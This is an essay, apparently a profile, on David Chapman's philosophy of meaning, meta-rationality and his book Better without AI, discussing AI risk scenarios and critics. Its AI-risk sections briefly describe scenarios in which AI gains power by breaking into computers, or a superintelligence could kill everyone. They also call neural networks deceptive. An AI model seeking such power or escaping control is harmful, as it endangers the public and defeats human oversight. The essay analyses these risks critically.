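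Chapman says, for example, that an eternalist expects there to be a correct answer about the purpose of a person's life, perhaps one laid down by God. A nihilist finds no such answer and decides that nothing has a point. A third response, which Chapman calls materialism, is to count only self-interested purposes as real, such as getting good things for yourself and the people close to you. Chapman said that everyone falls into this at times, even people who explicitly reject it. He thinks it is confused because it denies artistic and altruistic purposes, which people also have. He calls all three responses stances, meaning simple attitudes that someone can slip into without holding any theory, so refuting a theory may not dislodge them.

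Chapman thinks most purposes are not mysterious. During the conversation with Conner, he pointed to a salt shaker and said its meaning was obvious, because people use it to shake salt.

Some readers get stuck at this point. In *What is David Chapman talking about when he talks about "meaning"*, a question on the forum LessWrong, someone who had read the whole book said they had never understood what the word refers to. Chapman's examples include food when you are hungry and a stranger in the street who turns to look back at you. The reader agreed that hungry people care about food and that the backward glance tells you something, but asked how such examples refute nihilism, since a nihilist could agree with all of that. One commenter suggested reading "meaning" as "purpose", and took Chapman to mean that meaning is not *only* subjective, since people learn from each other what things mean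 and then treat it as fact. The reader replied that this might explain why people hold their ethical beliefs but gives no reason to think those beliefs are right.

The objection works against the examples. They answer someone who says that nothing has meaning in any sense, but a nihilist usually denies only that anything matters apart from what people happen to want. Chapman could reply that "apart from" brings back the eternalist assumption. The absence of meaning outside people's dealings with the world is bad news only if you thought meaning had to be there. This reply might well help someone in despair, but it doesn't help two people settle a moral disagreement. The book has little to offer on that, because its ethics chapter is mostly unwritten. In 2026 Chapman said that no system of ethics is the correct one and that what is right is often nebulous, but that people should still try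 to do right.

A reader made a similar complaint to Chapman himself, saying they had read the entire site and couldn't tell whether they had already solved the problem of meaning or were too confused to notice it existed. Chapman replied that he didn't know either, and asked what had kept them reading.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion instead accused Chapman of promoting Buddhism without admitting it, by setting up two extremes so that his own middle way looks like the only sensible option. Buddhism does influence his work, but he is open about it. Meaningness names Mipham's treatise as its root text and says that the word "eternalism" comes from Buddhism. Chapman also calls the Buddhist analysis of eternalism and nihilism "a godawful mess".

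### Meta-rationality

Chapman's second large project applies the same ideas to technical work. Its subject is meta-rationality, the skill of judging when and how to use formal methods, given the context and purpose. His book on it, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, takes its title from a dialogue in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, by the AI researcher Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but can't see any because it is in the cells of the eggplant. Chapman says that to judge whether the answer was true, you have to know why the person asked. The answer is useless to a thirsty person but useful to someone trying to keep the refrigerator completely dry.

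He considers Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* the closest thing there is to a manual. Schön watched experts in five technical fields and found that the formulas they had learned in graduate school applied only once somebody had turned the situation into a well-defined problem. Chapman's example in Meaningness is a software project behind schedule. The manager will probably adjust a Gantt chart, which shows tasks as bars on a timeline. But the manager is actually dealing with a group of people squabbling, and changing the chart helps only if the manager understands how it relates to what those people are doing. No fixed method covers this part of the job. Chapman insists that it takes a lot of deliberate practical work and is not mystical.

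His introductory lesson uses Bongard problems, a kind of visual puzzle that also interested Hofstadter. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a rule that all the pictures on one side follow and all those on the other side break. In an easy one, the left side might have only triangles and the right side only circles. In a harder one, both sides might have a mix of shapes, with the small shape always inside the large one on the left and outside it on the right. Counting corners in the second puzzle, however accurately, won't solve it. The solver has to guess which features matter, describe the pictures in those terms, and look again if that fails. Once they find the right features, checking the rule is routine.

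Ordinary rationality covers checking a guess, but making the guess and looking again are closer to what Chapman means by meta-rationality. He describes the lesson as introducing kinds of insight that "respect, but transcend, systematic rationality". Solving the puzzles also differs from what he and Kaelbling had automated, because a Bongard problem doesn't come with a list of features. G could learn which of its inputs mattered, but its designers had already decided what the inputs were.

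Chapman finds the same pattern in Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Scientists can reason in the usual way as long as their categories work. When the categories stop working, scientists have to compare and modify them, and invent new ones, which takes a different kind of thinking.

How people acquire the skill is less clear. Chapman relies on the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan, who describes adults as moving from a way of being that is not yet systematic to a systematic one, and in some cases to a third, in which they can step back from any system and use it where it fits. Each move is supposed to reorganize the whole person. Chapman thinks the theory is substantially right, but said that neither he nor anyone else understands the last move very well. He has noticed that some readers get nothing from Kegan's work, and in Meaningness he tentatively suggests that the framework doesn't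 apply to everyone.

### The "meaning crisis"

In 2025 Chapman wrote a series on nobility and how to cultivate it. He returned to *Meaningness* in the conversation with Conner the following spring. Conner had written an essay comparing it with the work of John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist who gave a fifty-hour lecture series called *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. As Conner summarized it, Vervaeke believes that people in the Bronze Age found meaning all around them. Religion and philosophy later moved it to a separate, divine realm, and modern thought then cut off access to that realm. Vervaeke wants to use four kinds of practice, involving dialogue, imagination, mindfulness and bodily movement, to restore what people have lost.

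Chapman replied that people have lost nothing except the credibility of eternalism, and are better off without it. He said nobody making breakfast has a problem of meaning, so the Bronze Age way of being is still available and people live that way much of the time. He also pointed out that Vervaeke's practices seemed to come from the period when meaning first became a problem, and asked why they would solve it now if they didn't then.

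Other parts of his case were weaker. He dated the collapse of eternalism to 1971 and said people born since then can't really believe in any grand theory of meaning. In his view, most people who think they are Christians actually believe in a vague, kindly God who resembles a therapist. He offered no evidence that this is true of believers in general. He also said he had read only a few of Vervaeke's papers and watched about two of the lectures.

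Vervaeke asks how people pick out what is relevant from everything around them, and Chapman said his doctoral thesis was about the same problem. Sonja had to solve a small version of it to work out which amulet an adviser meant. Chapman thought Vervaeke's explanation was probably wrong, but he didn't say why, because he thought it had little bearing on the meaning crisis.

Conner mainly criticized *Meaningness* for not giving readers much to do. Chapman agreed that the practices it sketches are not well worked out. He now presents meta-rationality as a practice for working with nebulosity, though most of his book on it is also unwritten. He has also gone back to Vajrayana, the branch of Buddhism that he practiced intensively from about 1998 to 2008 and now teaches. He told Conner that he was in his sixties, had far more to say than time to write it, and that his thinking no longer fit into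 the tables of stances in *Meaningness*.

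## Why did he return to AI in 2023, and what does he argue?

Chapman put *Better without AI* on the web as a free book in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In its blurb, he wrote that people had long dismissed AI's potential because it sounded like science fiction, but that the new text generators had made it impossible to dismiss. A 216-page paperback followed on December 29. Matt Arnold read the whole book aloud on the podcast *Fluidity*, with Chapman's permission.

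His other reason for writing was a gap he saw between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics mostly studies how governments and companies use current systems to sort people unfairly, while AI safety mostly studies hypothetical future systems that could cause human extinction. Chapman thought it was a mistake to dismiss the first set of concerns as insignificant or the second as improbable, though he wrote that both are easy to dismiss. But he was more interested in the dangers in between, and he thought neither field had proposed much that was likely to work.

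Chapman calls these dangers moderate apocalypses, social disasters that recent or near-future AI could cause without any malevolent machine. "Moderate" only means less bad than extinction. He means events on the scale of the worst wars and oppressions in history, and he describes disasters that kill "only a few million people" as run-of-the-mill by comparison.

### The case for shutting AI down

Chapman accepts that AI might kill everyone, and he explores one way it could happen soon. He thinks AI is more likely to crush people's ability to make sense of the world, and therefore their ability to act in it. Nobody knows how current systems work, what their full capabilities are, or what their wider effects will be. Yet they already make major social and cultural decisions, such as which news and opinions people see.

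He expects this to spread. Governments will take drastic actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and companies will find their own strategies incomprehensible. Once-respected sources will publish persuasive nonsense. People may then become helpless, or they may revolt against the machines and do most of the damage themselves by destroying systems they need to survive.

In weighing AI's benefits against its risks, Chapman says people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios that end badly, and none that end well. He wants society to shut AI down unless someone finds a specific path to a good future and good reason to trust it.

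The number of scenarios is a poor guide to the size of the risk. People who worry about AI write scenarios to show what could go wrong, while a good outcome might consist of many small improvements that nobody would bother to write up as a story. The count does support the weaker claim that anyone who promises enormous benefits should be able to say how they would come about.

### From advertising to war

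One of Chapman's scenarios needs only modest improvements on the technology of 2023. It starts with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on a social network or video site. The company running them is a composite of the big technology firms that Chapman calls Mooglebook. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Mooglebook earns its money from advertising, so it trains its recommender to keep people engaged. Nobody gives the program any instructions about politics.
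2. Angry political material holds people's attention, so the recommender shows more of it. People who want an audience write more of whatever spreads. New ideologies develop this way without anyone designing them.
3. Text generators trained for the same purpose start to produce the material themselves, in much larger quantities.
4. People act on what they read. Political movements grow and fight each other, and the conflict eventually becomes a world war.

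Chapman made parts of the story absurd on purpose. He also refers to *Sort by Controversial*, a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which programmers accidentally train a machine to write statements that turn any group of people against each other.

The recommender in this story doesn't want anything, including a war. Chapman argues that a disaster scenario is still a risk without "real" agency, in reply to the many people who reject AI risk because they think machines can't have real goals. He also thinks it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilization.

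There is some evidence on the early steps. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the sites, so ranking does hold people's attention. But they did not become measurably less polarized, so there was no sign that ranking quickly makes individuals more extreme. The experiment can't rule out the slower process Chapman describes, in which ranking changes what everybody writes, because the people around the participants still had ordinary feeds.

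### The seven actions

Chapman addresses his advice to the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders, and governments. He recommends seven actions:

1. End digital surveillance. Chapman considers databases of personal information a main resource for harmful AI. The references in *Fluidity*'s *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) include a US government lawsuit against Kochava, a company that sold data tracking people to places such as reproductive health clinics and places of worship. Individuals can install a blocker, which the FBI also recommends, and can press legislators for privacy laws.
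2. Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity. In many scenarios, an AI gains power by breaking into computers, which is easy because companies have little incentive to secure them. Engineers need to build safer systems, and governments need to require them.
3. Mistrust machine learning. Chapman considers the technology unreliable in ways that nobody can fix. He wants people to avoid it, governments to regulate it and developers to replace it.
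4. Fight unsafe AI with science and engineering. Researchers should find out how current systems work and what specific risks they carry, and funders should pay for this neglected work.
5. Spurn artificial ideology. This one is for everybody, since the ideologies in the Mooglebook scenario spread only if people take them up.
6. Recognize that AI is probably net harmful. Chapman thinks this is true of current and near-future systems even without the longer-term risks. He tells people to shut them down, "not pussyfoot around" hoping to make them safe.
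7. Create a negative public image for AI. Chapman says most of the money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may mainly want to improve its own image. If AI became unpopular, the industry would lose its reason to pay.

The first two would be worth doing even if Chapman were wrong about everything else, because stolen data and insecure computers already harm people. The sixth depends on much more of his argument being right. It is also hard to reconcile with his worry that it may be too late to shut the dangerous systems down, although he could say that this worry is a reason to hurry.

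### *Gradient Dissent*

The third action depends on a technical case that Chapman makes in *Gradient Dissent*, a companion to the book. The title is a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Chapman argues that neural networks are expensive, poorly understood, "unfixably unreliable", deceptive, hungry for data and limited in what they can do. He coined "backpropaganda" for misleading ways of talking about them, including the word "neural".

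Chapman thinks the field progressed by varying its mechanisms and seeing what worked, with little theory to guide it. Most experiments treat the network as a black box and study what happens during training. He wants to know what a trained network does when it carries out a task, explained in terms of that task. Without such explanations, he says, AI isn't engineering, because engineering rests on scientific understanding.

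His main example is image classification. In 2015 a blogger showed that a classifier mistook a leopard-print sofa for a big cat. In February 2016, according to *Fluidity*, Chapman first suggested in public that such programs were probably "cheating" by relying on color and texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of idea in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*. When shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, people usually saw a cat, but standard networks tended to answer "elephant". Chapman concluded that these networks get their power from checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once.

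That was a good guess about the networks of the time, but it applied less well to neural networks in general. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023), which Chapman also cites, describes a much larger network that relied far more on shape, as people do.

For text generation, Chapman suggested separating language skill from knowledge of facts. A small network would handle the language and look up the facts in a large collection of documents. RETRO, a system he cites, performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of text with 25 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Chatbots now routinely search the web before they answer, but their developers added search to very large networks instead of switching to small ones. Chapman was not sure he wanted the idea to succeed, because a more reliable text generator would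 also be more powerful.

This is also where he draws most on his years in AI. The book's blurb gives his doctorate as a credential and calls *Vision, Instruction, and Action* his "previous book on the topic". *Gradient Dissent* reaches further back, to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) and to Daniel Hillis's 1986 book on the Connection Machine, the computer Chapman had used for WOMBAT. For his complaint that AI is neither science nor engineering, he refers readers to an essay he wrote in 2017, *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*

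### Is superintelligence the real danger?

Many people in AI safety would say that Chapman worries about the wrong thing, because a moderate apocalypse is a secondary problem if a machine much more intelligent than any person could kill everyone.

Chapman argues that intelligence is frightening only if it brings power. A stupid machine that controls what billions of people read may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can't affect anything. He therefore recommends guarding against specific powers that an AI might plausibly gain, such as the ability to break into computers. He thinks it is futile to ask when superintelligence will arrive, because nobody has coherently described what it would be or how it would come about.

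He also says that superintelligence scenarios reduce the future to two outcomes, infinitely good or infinitely bad. He grants that both are possible, but he doesn't think people can reason about them or act on them. He thinks messier futures are probably more likely and certainly easier to influence.

His advice about powers is useful whichever side is right, since better security would hinder a superintelligent machine as well as a human criminal. It is less convincing as a reason to set superintelligence aside. A sufficiently capable system might find a route to power that nobody had thought to guard, and specific precautions would give little protection against that. People who fear superintelligence also don't need to know exactly what it would be like in order to support slowing down, which is close to what Chapman wants anyway.

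### Is AI less powerful than he says?

Other critics think Chapman takes the industry's claims too seriously. In *Moderate apocalypses*, a January 2025 discussion on the website MetaFilter, a commenter objected to his statement that powerful AI is here. The commenter called the technology "an impressive demo" that was less powerful than its makers claimed, and said nobody knew what it would eventually cost.

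Much of this need not undermine Chapman's argument. He says current AI poses apocalyptic risks even if the technology never improves, and *Gradient Dissent* is full of complaints about how badly it works. Even a crude recommender system can do harm if enough people use it.

Later progress in AI has also weakened both the objection and Chapman's own claim that neural networks are inherently limited. According to *The case for AI safety* (feifan, 2026), an OpenAI model made progress in May 2026 on the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Nobody had improved on Paul Erdős's approach since 1946. The mathematician Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

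Unreliability matters less in mathematics, where people can check a proof without knowing how the machine found it, than in fields where there is nothing similar to check. In *The growing AI backlash*, Marcus still calls language models unreliable and considers generative AI a net negative for society outside coding and a handful of other fields. Much of his list of harms, which includes disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to education, overlaps with Chapman's.

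### Can people get the benefits without it?

Chapman takes the hope for medical progress seriously and calls it an altruistic reason to build more powerful AI. But he thinks AI may be unnecessary for that progress, or even irrelevant to it. He would rather remove the obstacles institutions put in scientists' way, study what exceptional scientists do differently, and encourage "scenius", the communal creativity of small groups that produce many breakthroughs. He also argues that progress depends on experiments, and that proposals to speed it up by automating them with AI appear mistaken. He makes an exception for "narrow" systems built for particular technical tasks, which he considers probably feasible, useful and safe.

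The drug rentosertib fits this exception fairly well. Insilico Medicine used AI built for drug discovery to find it as a treatment for lung scarring. "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3" (September 2026) announces what the company calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. AI helped find the candidate, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait for results, much as Chapman's point about experiments would suggest. The drug also complicates the argument of *Gradient Dissent*, because generative drug discovery relies on the kind of neural network that Chapman wants to replace.

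The unit distance problem is harder to square with Chapman's argument. Mathematicians had gone 80 years without finding a better approach than Erdős's, and mathematical results don't have to wait for clinical trials. It is no longer plausible that AI is irrelevant to discovery in general, though Chapman could fairly reply that his chapters are about technological progress and that proving a theorem is different from curing a disease.

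The same progress lends some support to his fear about understanding. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. It allows both authors and reviewers to use AI.

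This is a small version of what Chapman predicted, since experts can now put their names on work they can't understand. But the committee noticed the problem and wrote rules to deal with it, rather than responding with helplessness or revolt. A conference can do this more easily than a whole society because its members agree on what it means to understand a proof and can question an author who doesn't seem to understand the one submitted.

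### A bad image without a loss of funding

Chapman's seventh action has largely come about, though there is no sign that his book caused it. Salon (2026) reported a Pew poll in which 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be positive for society, 40 percent expected it to be negative, 31 percent expected it to be equally good and bad, and 13 percent were unsure. Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent would oppose a data center in their neighborhood and 14 percent would support one.

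Companies kept building data centers when, by Chapman's theory of funding, they should have been losing interest. Krugman mentions a proposed site in Utah twice the size of Manhattan. The theory made some sense when Google and Facebook paid for much of the research out of advertising revenue. It works less well now that companies sell AI directly, because they don't need the public to like them if people keep buying. The hostility also looks little like the revolt Chapman feared, since opposing a data center next door is ordinary local politics and doesn't destroy anything people depend on.

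### Reception, and what he has said since

The book found some prominent admirers but does not seem to have reached a large audience. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman as "good on scary AI". One Goodreads reader wrote in November 2024 that the book had changed their thinking about the threat of AI more than any other book in 20 years. The paperback had only ten ratings there, seven with four or five stars.

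The *Fluidity* episodes continued until January 2025, but they are readings of what Chapman had already written. On his website, Chapman still describes AI as harmful and risky, and in *Meaningness* he adds that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance". He published his conversation with Andrew Conner in April 2026 with a machine-made transcript. He put "AI" in quotation marks and warned readers that the transcript was inaccurate and in places misleading.
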